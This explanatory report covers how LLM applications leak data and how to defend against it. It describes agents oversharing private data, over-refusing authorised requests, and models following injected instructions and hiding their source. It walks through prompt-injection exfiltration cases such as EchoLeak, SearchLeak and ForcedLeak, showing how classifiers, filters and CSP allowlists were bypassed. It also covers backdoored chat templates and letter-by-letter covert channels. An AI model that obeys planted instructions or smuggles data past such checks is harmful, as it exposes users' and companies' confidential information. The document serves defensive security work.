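| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered |
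|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them. It also covers one of the books for which extraction worked better. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. A private letter that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to extract than a famous novel with many copies online.

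A published novel isn't confidential, and the results matter most for copyright, but personal details in training data could come out in the same way. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has no copy of the training data to compare the response with. The model's developer does, so it is better placed to run this check.

### Tool calls, reasoning and logs

OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* describes applications that expose data through their output. The 2026 edition is broader. According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, it covers any unauthorised channel, including tool-call arguments, reasoning traces, retrieved passages and logs. The timing or length of a reply can also count. OWASP advises applying the same redaction rules to each channel as to the final answer.

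El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured in *AgentLeak* how often a check on the final answer would miss a leak. They gave pairs of cooperating agents 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, using five models from 2024. Each task came with private data and a list of the items the agents needed to share. In 41.7% of the runs, the final answer leaked nothing but the agents had passed private data to each other. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the user a harmless appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

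For these figures, El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever one agent gives another more data than the task requires, even if both belong to the same company and no outsider sees the data. Tool calls are more worrying because they can carry data to an outside service. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, and the rates for logs were generally higher. On a set of tasks with no attacker, filtering the final answer cut leaks in it from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages between agents and in shared memory stayed at 31% because the filter did not cover them.

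Reasoning traces can also disclose confidential data. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested models from four families with other people's protected records in the context. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer.

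Turning on reasoning can reduce leaks in the final answer while exposing more data overall. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the share of final answers that leaked data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked data in either the answer or the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, which would defeat a filter looking for the original wording.

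*Leaky Thoughts* (2025) examined 200 hand-labelled leaks and attributed most of those in the reasoning to simple recall, in which the model restated the private data as it worked. Showing users a summary of the reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a password to protect. The model almost never revealed it in an answer, but the reasoning summaries supplied by Google's service often included it.

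Logging can undo redaction. David C recommends considering a full log of input and output, but that log would also contain every secret that the filter removed from the reply. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log enough to investigate a leak and to protect the logs from leaking too.

### Who is asking

Whether data is confidential depends on who receives it. A payroll manager may need to see an employee's salary, but a coworker has no right to it. The salary would look the same in a response to either person, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish a permitted disclosure from a leak.

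*Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting in which it happens. Under this theory, wrongly withholding information is also a failure. For example, a filter that removed every salary would protect employees but make the assistant useless to the payroll department.

Models make this distinction poorly unless the application tells them who is authorised. *SudoBench* (2026) gave AI agents pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that looked identical without information about authorisation. The models refused only 40% of the unauthorised requests without that information and 86% with it. But they still completed only 61% to 63% of the authorised requests. In 22% of these failures, they refused because the material was sensitive, such as HR data, when they should have checked the requester's rights.

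Newer models may do better. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 93.1% of runs on 24 controlled tasks. On twelve of those tasks, it passed 86.1% of runs, and the weakest of the four models passed 30.6%. The margins of error are wide because there were so few tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of about one in seven on those twelve would still be too high for a payroll system.

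Ordinary software can make these decisions more reliably if it has the right information. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes separate checks outside the model to determine whether the user may ask about a particular person, whether the user's role covers that area of the business, and which fields to hide. In the salary example, a team leader might pass the first two checks and see an employee's job title and start date, but not their pay.

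An output filter needs the same information to make the same decision, and it must check that information against whoever will receive the reply, who isn't always the person who asked. A reply containing a customer's own order details could be appropriate in the chat window but become a breach if the support bot emails the transcript to someone else.

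## How can a link or an image in a response cause harm?

A link or an image in a response can send private data to a stranger, because a browser that requests a web address also transmits everything in that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses browsers request. An attacker with a server therefore only has to get someone's browser to request an address containing the data, then read the log. The data can go at the end of the address, in the middle, or, as Microsoft notes, in the first part of the server's name.

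### How a chat window sends the data

Markdown uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images, and the chat window turns the marked text into part of a web page. The user can click a link, but the browser fetches an image from its address as soon as it displays the response.

In Markdown exfiltration, hidden instructions make the model write an image whose address contains private data. The user's browser sends out that data when it automatically requests the image, so the model doesn't need an email tool or internet access.

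The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading such images that May, and OpenAI added a first, partial check in December. Rehberger says that dozens of similar flaws have been found in AI products since then.

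### Images, clicked links and link previews

Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat used a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules a website sends to the browser to limit where a page may load content from. A CSP can block images from unknown servers, but data can still leak in ways the image rules don't cover.

| Route | What triggers the request | What sends the request | Do the chat page's image rules apply? |
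|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The chat window displays the response | The user's browser | Yes |
| Clicked link | The user clicks | The user's browser | No |
| Link preview | A messaging app receives the response | Usually the messaging company's server | No |

Requiring a click offers limited protection, because the model can give a link any wording and the user has reason to trust the assistant's answer. Willison (2024) describes an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's Slack messages. The attack made Slack AI show the victim a link that, when clicked, would send an access key from the victim's private channel to the attacker's server.

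Link previews can leak data without a click. When someone posts a link in Slack, Telegram or Discord, the app fetches the page to show its title and a picture, which developers call unfurling. If an AI agent posts the link, the app's request also sends the site any private data in the address. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through such apps, was exposed to this leak with its default Telegram settings. Turning previews off in OpenClaw's configuration stopped the leak. Willison (2024), citing an earlier post by Rehberger, notes that developers of Slack apps can also turn previews off for the messages their apps post. The agent's developer has to know about this setting, because a link that is harmless until clicked in one app may leak data as soon as it is posted in another.

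Images can also leak data in places that the developer did not think of as part of the chat. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without asking for approval. Opening the message loaded external images, which could send data to an attacker, including download links that opened the user's files without a login. PromptArmor found a similar problem in the page where OpenAI's business customers read their applications' logs. The page displayed Markdown images, so a developer who opened a logged response could trigger a leak that the application itself had blocked.

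### EchoLeak and its four layers

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used one email to get past all of the several defences that Microsoft 365 Copilot had against this kind of leak. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) explains each step in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. An outsider without access to Copilot can still email an employee. If Copilot later retrieves that email while answering an ordinary question, the attacker's text enters the same context as the company's documents. To make retrieval more likely, researchers wrote a long email with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave.

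Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Many innocent business emails also ask someone to gather information, so the classifier had little to distinguish the attack from ordinary mail. Ravia adds that good examples of real injections for training are scarce. More examples would help, but a stronger fix is to exclude external email from answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, recommends this as a default, though it would make Copilot less useful to people such as salespeople, whose work depends on customers' emails.

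The next layer, an output filter, removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers so that an employee could not click one and send data away. It recognised the common Markdown form, where the address directly follows the link's text, but missed links that put the address on a separate line, like a footnote. Adding that form to the filter would fix this case, but the next overlooked form would cause the same failure. A more lasting repair is to convert the response to HTML first, using the same software as the chat window, and then check every address in the result. Alternatively, Reddy and Gujral suggest allowing a small, safe part of Markdown and removing everything else.

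The attack still needed a click, so the researchers switched from a link to an image, which the browser would fetch by itself. Copilot's redaction also covered outside images, but images can be written in the same footnote-like form that got links past it. The defense can be stricter for images than for links, because people seldom need an assistant to show them a picture from an arbitrary website. The chat window can refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote, however the image is written.

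The last layer, the CSP, blocked the image at first because the attacker's server was not among the roughly 30 sources it allowed. But several entries covered every server under a large Microsoft domain, and some of those servers would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a service in Teams that didn't require this. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the CSP allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the data in it. The fix is to list only the exact servers the page needs and to leave out any that forward requests to an address the sender chooses.

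The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot did not cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim disclosed it on June 11, and confirmed that it had affected no customers. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Rehberger had already described a zero-click image leak in 2023, so whether EchoLeak was the first depends on what counts as an agent and as a click. Ravia's narrower claim is more convincing. In earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to the hostile page or document, or the attacker could take only certain data. With EchoLeak, the employee only had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved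 the email.

Reddy and Gujral favour strict CSPs, lists of permitted domains and controlled image servers as defences against the automatic leak. They expect that marking outside text in the prompt would not have been enough to stop it. They based these judgements on the public reports and did not run experiments. Their reasoning about the CSP is still sound, because the attack could not have worked if the CSP had allowed neither relay.

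### SearchLeak and the order of events

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that combined three weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack got past a safeguard that neutralised the dangerous image too late.

The search page accepted a query as part of its web address, and Copilot followed any instructions in that query. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to the real Microsoft page and send it to an employee. Clicking the link was enough to make Copilot follow them with the employee's access to email, calendar and files. Security software that looks for suspicious domains was unlikely to flag the link, because it led to Microsoft.

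In Varonis's demonstration, the instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Stealing a subject line can matter because many services put one-time login codes there.

Microsoft had a safeguard for dangerous markup in Copilot's answers. It wrapped each answer in a code block, which makes a browser show markup as plain text. However, it did this only after Copilot had finished writing. Like most chatbots, Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and during that time the page treated the markup as live. The events happened in this order:

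1. Copilot wrote the image's markup as part of its answer.
2. The browser recognised an image and requested it, sending the email's title.
3. Copilot finished the answer.
4. The safeguard turned the whole answer into harmless text.

Anyone who inspected the finished answer would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

The page's CSP should still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing has a feature that finds pictures similar to one at a given address, and Bing's own server fetches that picture. The browser sent its request to Bing, which then requested the attacker's address with the email title in it. EchoLeak used the same kind of relay in Teams. Bing was in the list of allowed image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier, so searching that list for servers that forward requests might have found it.

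Microsoft has fixed the flaw and rated it critical. But The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

Varonis advises companies to sanitise responses when they are displayed, never later. An application can hold back the whole response until the filter has finished, but users then wait longer for text that normally starts to appear within a second or so. It can instead show plain text immediately and hold back each link or image until the filter has checked its complete address. This keeps most of the speed but doesn't help with checks that need the whole response, such as measuring how much of the system prompt a response repeats.

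### When an allowed domain isn't safe

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used a trusted server that forwarded the data. In other cases, an allowlist of domains failed without any forwarding.

ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent for customer records. An attacker could put instructions in the description field of a public enquiry form. When an employee later asked about that enquiry, the agent would look up other customers' details and put them in the address of an image. The page's content security policy (CSP) still allowed images from a former Salesforce domain whose registration had lapsed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought the domain for as little as $5. Noma's researchers bought it, and the data arrived in their server's log.

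Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce secured the domain again, corrected its Content Security Policy (CSP) and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted addresses. An allowlist is correct only while the same people own its domains, so somebody has to keep checking who owns them.

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, had a CSP that allowed images from the Google domain that hosts shared documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form, and a form can store data sent in a web address. In January 2026 Willison described an attack in which a hostile email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to the attacker's form. Regular checks of ownership would not have helped, because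 Google owned the domain throughout. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

Redirects can also get a link past a safety check. Tenable (2025) found that Bing's search results use links that start at Bing and then send the browser to the listed site. ChatGPT's safety check at the time accepted links to Bing, so it accepted these too, and images loaded through them.

Before adding a domain to an allowlist, a developer therefore has to check whether a stranger could use it to collect data or forward data elsewhere. A server that holds only the company's own pictures passes this test. Large general-purpose domains, which developers are most tempted to allow, usually fail it.

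### What each defence costs

Blocking all outside images is the simplest way to stop automatic leaks from a chat window. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that the Gemini assistant does not display images with external addresses, so EchoLeak's image trick would not work there. An email assistant loses little from such a block. A shop needs product photos, but it could have the model name a product and let the application add the picture, so the model never writes an image address.

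Links are harder to handle because people need them. Gemini checks links with Google Safe Browsing, which identifies dangerous sites, and replaces a suspicious link with a note that it has been removed. This should work well against known phishing sites, but it is less suited to data leaks, because an attacker can set up a new server with no bad reputation and receive the leaked data in the link's address. Tenable also observed that Gemini routed links through a Google address, which gives Google a chance to intervene after the user clicks.

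An allowlist of domains handles new servers better because it rejects any domain not on the list. OpenAI decided that an allowlist alone was not enough for ChatGPT, partly because of redirects and partly because its users visit far more sites than any list could cover. A strict list would produce constant warnings, which people learn to click through. That objection applies to a general assistant, but the lamp shop's chatbot only has to link to the shop, the delivery company and perhaps a payment service, so a short list would rarely block a link it needs.

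A CSP adds protection because the browser enforces it separately from the filter. If the filter misses an unusual form of Markdown, the browser can still refuse to load the image. Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default and allowing only the few servers the page needs. The main drawback is maintenance, since an image from a new supplier won't load until someone updates the policy. A CSP also covers only the page that carries it, so it would not have protected a Copilot Cowork user who opened the email in another program.

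Companies can also route images through a proxy, their own server that fetches images for the browser. Reddy and Gujral describe a version in which the application signs each approved address and the approval expires after a short time. The proxy blocks any address without a valid signature. This protection fails if the application signs every address the model writes, because the proxy will then deliver the stolen data itself, as the Teams service did.

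Some products show users the address and ask whether to open it. This suits links better than images, because approving every image would be tedious. Users might recognise their own name in a long address, but an attacker can encode it as seemingly meaningless letters and digits. OpenAI has a better version, called Safe Url, that tries to detect when an address contains something the assistant learned in the conversation. According to OpenAI, it then either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another approach.

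### OpenAI's rule on public addresses

In January 2026 OpenAI described a rule that checks a link's exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores the public web, builds an index of addresses without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, the software looks for it in the index. If it is there, it existed before the conversation and so is unlikely to contain the user's data. If it isn't, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

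An image address with Maya's email scrambled into it would fail this test, even on a reputable server. The test would also have rejected the specially built addresses in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, though they began with trusted Microsoft domains. However, it triggers warnings for new pages and private documents, because no public crawler has visited them. It also depends on an index that is practical for OpenAI to maintain but not for a small shop.

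The rule makes leaks slower without ending them. Rehberger points out that an attacker could get a set of ordinary pages into the index, one for each letter and digit, and have the assistant visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Each address is public, so each passes the check. The information is in the choice of address. If there are N addresses to choose from, one visit can transmit at most

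log₂ N bits

With 36 pages, each visit sends about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter or digit. Copying a long document this way would take thousands of visits, but a six-digit login code would take six. An attacker with thousands of indexed pages could send more per visit. Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper.

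Willison reports that Ayush Paul later used the same idea successfully against Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that came from the user, from a search, or from pages the tool had already fetched. In 2026 Paul built a site whose nested links let Claude spell out a user's name, city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found inside fetched pages.

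### Uneven use of the defences

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, such as its injection classifier, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, such as blocking outside images, which rule out a particular attack by design. Microsoft says it blocked outside images and some untrusted links after Rehberger reported a data leak through images. For actions it can't make safe in either way, it asks for the user's consent, so Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

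Experiments support the preference for fixed controls, at least for agents that can make web requests themselves. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put hostile instructions in the titles and descriptions of web pages that an agent previewed automatically. The agent sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Defences in the prompt helped little, while domain allowlists and checks on redirects worked considerably better. The agent used one small open model and the attacks were simple, so the ranking of the defences is more useful than the exact percentages.

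A company may know the right defence but not use it everywhere. Google published its account of Gemini's image blocking in June 2025. In November, a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's new coding tool, leaked data through Markdown images, and said that Google had called this intended behaviour. Google's bug-reporting page, however, listed data leaks from Antigravity as a known issue that Google was working to fix. Checkmarx, a security company, demonstrated an automatic leak in Copilot Chat and says that Microsoft did not commit to fixing it because Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability. Rehberger says that OpenAI's first check was missing from its iPhone and Mac apps, and he expects uneven adoption to remain a risk with the new rule.

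### Links that lead somewhere harmful

A link that carries no private data can still lead the user somewhere harmful. An attacker who can influence an assistant's answer can make it recommend a phishing page, which imitates a real site to collect passwords or payments, and the recommendation appears to come from the assistant. Android Authority reports a demonstration in which invisible text in an email made Gemini recommend a malicious site that supposedly sold a good phone at a discount. Google reportedly did not treat this as a security bug. Rehberger showed that Gemini in Google Colab, a tool for writing and running code, could be made to offer a link straight into a video meeting, where a scammer could be waiting.

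The defences against leaks only partly protect users from links to malicious pages. A phishing address can be short, public and free of user data, so it could pass OpenAI's index check. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy. A reputation service such as Safe Browsing is more useful here, as is a short allowlist if the product only needs to link to a few sites.

A bad link can also come from the software that prepares the model's input. Models that anyone can download come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation and adds role tags before the model reads it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested templates with a hidden addition. When the user's question included a harmless phrase asking for references, the template added an instruction to include the attacker's address as a helpful source.

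On average, the models put the address in plain view in about 90% of answers. They included it in 81% when the template asked for it in a hidden comment, and in 67% when it asked for an encoded version. They never produced it when the template was clean or the question lacked the trigger phrase. Each rate for a single model came from 100 or 200 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference.

These figures measure how reliably models follow an instruction that someone has already placed in a trusted position. They don't measure how often people receive malicious links in ordinary use, which also depends on how many tampered templates are in circulation. A company can reduce the risk by checking the template as carefully as any other code it downloads. The output filter can also catch the address, because the response contains it in all three forms, including the comment that the user can't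 see. The filter has to decode the encoded form before checking it.

Models can also invent addresses with no attacker involved. A model asked for a company's login page may write an address that follows the usual pattern but doesn't exist. The user gets an error, unless someone has registered the address and put a fake login page there. Attackers do the same with the names of nonexistent software packages that coding assistants recommend. Checking links against an index of public addresses would catch an invented address at first, because no crawler could have found it. Once an attacker has registered the address and linked to it from other sites, it may enter the index. A company's chatbot can avoid the problem by taking login and payment links from a fixed list instead of letting the model write them.

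Addresses in generated code need the same checks. A program might download a file from an address, or send its results to one, that appears only as a quoted string. A filter that examines only Markdown links and images will miss that address. The program sends the request when somebody runs it, not when the user reads the response.

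## What goes wrong when software runs or renders what the model wrote?

Software that receives a model's response may treat part of it as an instruction, because browsers, databases and shells all use ordinary characters to mark instructions. An angle bracket starts a tag on a web page, and an apostrophe ends a piece of text in a database query. If the model writes one of these characters and nothing neutralises it, the software acts on whatever comes next.

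These flaws are older than language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examined eight classes of web vulnerability and concluded that the model usually passes an attacker's text to a component that was already vulnerable, sometimes one the attacker couldn't reach directly. Most of the standard defences are therefore old too, but each works only for the sink it was designed for.

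### One sentence in three sinks

Suppose the lamp shop's assistant writes this harmless reply:

```
The O'Neill lamp takes one bulb <LED only>.
```

If the shop puts the reply straight into a web page, the browser takes the words in angle brackets for an unknown tag and hides them, so the customer never sees the warning about bulbs. HTML encoding replaces the special characters with codes:

```
The O&#39;Neill lamp takes one bulb &lt;LED only&gt;.
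```

The browser turns the codes back into an apostrophe and brackets on the screen, but it no longer treats them as markup.

The shop also saves each reply in a database. A careless program builds the command by pasting the reply between two apostrophes:

```
INSERT INTO answers (reply) VALUES ('The O'Neill lamp takes one bulb <LED only>.')
```

The database reads the apostrophe in "O'Neill" as the end of the text and the rest of the sentence as part of the command. Here that only causes an error, but an attacker would choose words that form a valid command.

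HTML encoding would get this sentence through only if the encoder replaces apostrophes, and some encoders leave them alone because they do no harm in the text of a web page. When a query expects a number, the value has no apostrophes around it, so an attack may need only letters, digits and spaces, which HTML encoding doesn't change. The database would also store an HTML code in place of the apostrophe, so a search for "O'Neill" would miss the record.

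A parameterised query solves the problem properly:

```
INSERT INTO answers (reply) VALUES (?)
```

The program sends this command with a placeholder and supplies the reply separately. The database works out the command's structure before it handles the reply, so no character in the reply can change that structure. The database stores the reply exactly as the model wrote it, and the web page encodes the reply each time before displaying it.

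HTML encoding can make text more dangerous in a shell, which runs typed commands, because the codes it inserts contain ampersands and semicolons, and a shell treats both as the end of a command. The application therefore has to keep the original text and prepare it separately for each sink, as late as possible.

### Browsers

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into someone else's web page, and the browser runs it as part of that page. The script can then do whatever the logged-in user can do there. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case that Johann Rehberger demonstrated on DeepSeek's chat website in 2024. The request contained an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. The website then rendered the decoded markup as part of the page, and the script could read the token that kept the user logged in. The script appeared in plain form only in the response,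 so a check on the request would have found just a meaningless string.

The simplest repair is to insert the response as text. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* shows that in JavaScript this can mean changing one property, from innerHTML, which interprets markup, to textContent, which doesn't. However, the customer also loses working links, bold type and tables.

A shop that wants to keep formatting has to sanitise the response. As with the links in EchoLeak, it should do this after converting the Markdown to HTML. It then keeps only the tags and attributes on a short list, which is safer than removing forbidden ones because browsers support many obscure ways to run a script. It also has to check the addresses in links, since some kinds of address contain script. A Content Security Policy can block some scripts that get past the sanitiser.

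The application also has to apply these defences wherever it shows the response again. If it saves a response containing a script in a support ticket or chat history and later shows it without them, the script runs for whoever opens the page, as could have happened to Lenovo's support agents.

### Databases, when the model writes the query

Parameters work when a programmer writes the query and the model supplies only values. But many products let people ask questions about a database in plain language, and the model turns each question into a complete SQL query. Parameters can't help there, because the model writes the command itself.

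In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro and colleagues studied this design in chatbots built with LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. LangChain prompted the model for a query, extracted it from the response and ran it. As Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount, the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so an outsider could get the full users table by asking for it in English. Instructions in the prompt against deleting or changing data did not reliably stop attackers. In another attack, someone planted a record that made the chatbot tell other users there were no job postings. Checking the SQL would not have caught this, because the query was legitimate and the harm came from the text it returned.

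That study is three years old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success. They did not try to improve the prompts, so their result is evidence that the old wording has stopped working, but not that the design is safe.

The most reliable control is the database account's permissions. If the account is read-only, the database rejects any command to delete data, whatever the model writes. But a read-only account can still read every customer's address, so the developer also has to limit which tables and columns it can read. If the chatbot serves customers, the database should return only the rows that belong to the person asking.

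A second control is for the application to parse the query into its grammatical structure before running it, and accept it only if it is a single SELECT statement that reads only permitted tables. Searching the query for forbidden words is weaker because it would block an innocent search for reviews that contain the word "delete" and miss any harmful statement whose words nobody had listed. The application should also limit the number of rows and the running time, since a harmless-looking query can still overload the database.

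Auth0 recommends never running SQL that a model wrote. Instead, the model names an action, such as finding products in a category, and supplies the category. The application then runs a prepared query for that action, with the category as a parameter. This suits a shop, whose customers mostly ask about orders and products. It would frustrate an analyst who needs to ask questions no developer anticipated, so permissions and parsing are the better choice there.

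### Shells and code evaluators

A shell treats certain punctuation as a break between commands, so text meant as one command can contain two. aws-mcp-server, a program that lets AI assistants manage Amazon cloud services, had this flaw (CVE-2025-5277). The server gave the model a tool for running Amazon's own commands, but if the model added a separator and a second command, the server ran that too.

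Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain how an outsider could exploit this on a developer's own computer. The attacker hides instructions in a code repository file that the developer's assistant reads. When the developer asks for a list of storage folders, the model adds the attacker's command to the tool call. Only a filter that inspects tool calls could catch this. The standard fix, which follows the same principle as a parameterised query, is to start the intended program directly, without a shell, and pass it each argument separately. The developer should also restrict which programs and options the model can choose, because some options are harmful by themselves.

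Code evaluators are riskier because they treat everything they receive as an instruction. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in the part of LangChain that answered maths questions. The model turned each question into Python code, which LangChain ran. The code only needed to do arithmetic, but it could also open files and contact other servers. LangChain later switched to a library that evaluates only mathematical expressions. Langroid, another library for building AI applications, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-46725). It passed an expression from the model to a data-analysis tool that could run commands on the host computer.

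Model output can even reach a code evaluator before the application sees it. Ma and colleagues also list CVE-2025-9141, a flaw in how vLLM, a program for running models on a server, interpreted the model's tool calls. An output filter in the application would act too late because the serving software has already processed the response, so the only remedy is to fix and update that software.

If a product needs to run general code, no encoding can make that code safe, so the application has to run it in a sandbox that limits the damage it can do.

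### File paths and server requests

In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and a slash at the start means "begin at the top of the disk". A model that names a file can therefore point outside the folder the developer intended. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2025-5273, a flaw in the tool mcp-markdownify-server, as one that depends on the model choosing a tool or writing its arguments. An attacker's prompt could make the model request files from anywhere on the computer that ran the tool. The standard defence is to work out where the path leads and refuse any file outside the permitted folder. Having the application choose the file name, so that the model supplies only the contents, is safer still.

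A server that fetches web addresses has a similar weakness. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes the server request an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as an administration page that accepts connections only from the same computer. In CVE-2024-6587, an ordinary SSRF vulnerability in LiteLLM, the sender's own settings controlled the server's request, so the attack didn't need a model's output.

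Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the version that involves a model. They built a concert website whose assistant could fetch any address, with administration pages that outsiders could not open. They made four kinds of direct request to each of seven models, trying each kind ten times. Llama 3.3 70B fetched the forbidden page in all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In one kind of attack, the page carried out the action but returned an empty response.

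They then wrote a list of permitted addresses into the system prompt, which stopped every direct request. But when they hid an instruction in a concert review, claiming that the administration page was now on the list, Llama obeyed it ten times out of ten, compared with six out of ten without the stricter prompt. Another model's failures fell from five to none with the stricter prompt. The stricter prompt clearly didn't protect Llama, but the rise from six to ten is weak evidence that it did harm, because the ten attempts took place within one conversation and so weren't independent.

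The standard defence is to have the model supply only an identifier, such as a concert's, which the application checks and uses to build the address. If the model must supply addresses, the application has to convert each one to a standard form, reject internal addresses, and check every redirect as well. Firewall rules can block any internal destinations the application misses.

### Email and templates

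An email can pass through two sinks. A template engine fills in the message on the server, and then the recipient's email program displays it. Each has its own special characters.

Template engines such as Jinja, which is common in Python software, run the expressions they find between double braces. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application, documented in a 2025 study of AI agents, that used the model's response as a Jinja template. An attacker could get the model to write an expression that ran a command on the server. Writing the template in advance and inserting the model's text only as a value prevents this, because Jinja then copies any braces in the text without running what is between them.

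Email programs interpret HTML, so the application has to encode or sanitise the model's text for display. In an OWASP example, an attacker gets the model to put a script into a marketing email, and the script runs in vulnerable email programs. The application should also reject line breaks in subject lines and addresses, because a line break there can start a new header, such as one that adds a recipient.

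None of this stops a phishing message in plain, correctly encoded English, such as those that Inti De Ceukelaire got support bots to send.

### Terminals

Many coding assistants run in a terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. A terminal displays most characters but treats control sequences, which begin with an invisible "escape" character, as instructions. These sequences can change the text's colour, move the cursor, clear the screen or rename the window. In some terminals, they can also copy text to the clipboard or link visible words to a web address.

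If an assistant prints the model's response unchanged, the terminal executes any control sequences in it. An attacker who has planted instructions in a file could use these sequences to erase a warning from the screen, or to show the developer one command while copying another to the clipboard. An old flaw in the xterm terminal, CVE-2003-0063, was more serious. One sequence could set the window's title to a command, and a second could make xterm insert that title at the prompt as if the user had typed it. The fix was to turn off the feature that reported the title.

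HTML encoding doesn't help here because it leaves the escape character unchanged. The assistant should remove all control characters except line breaks and tabs, or replace them with visible symbols, and then add its own colours. It should also remove or replace these characters in its logs, because a developer may later open them in a terminal.

### How common are these flaws?

LLMSmith, an early tool for measuring this problem, searched the code of AI frameworks for paths from user input to functions that execute code, then tried to exploit those paths with prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports its early results, which were 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run code on the server. This rate of one in three applies only to the applications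 tested, at a time when many developers were building their first such products. The final LLMSmith results, published in 2024, list 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks.

Ma and colleagues took a broader and more recent view. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers worked out by hand whether each attack needed a model. Only 41 did:

| What happened to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
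|---|---|
| Software ran it as code or an expression | 20 |
| A database ran it as a query | 7 |
| It chose or controlled a tool | 7 |
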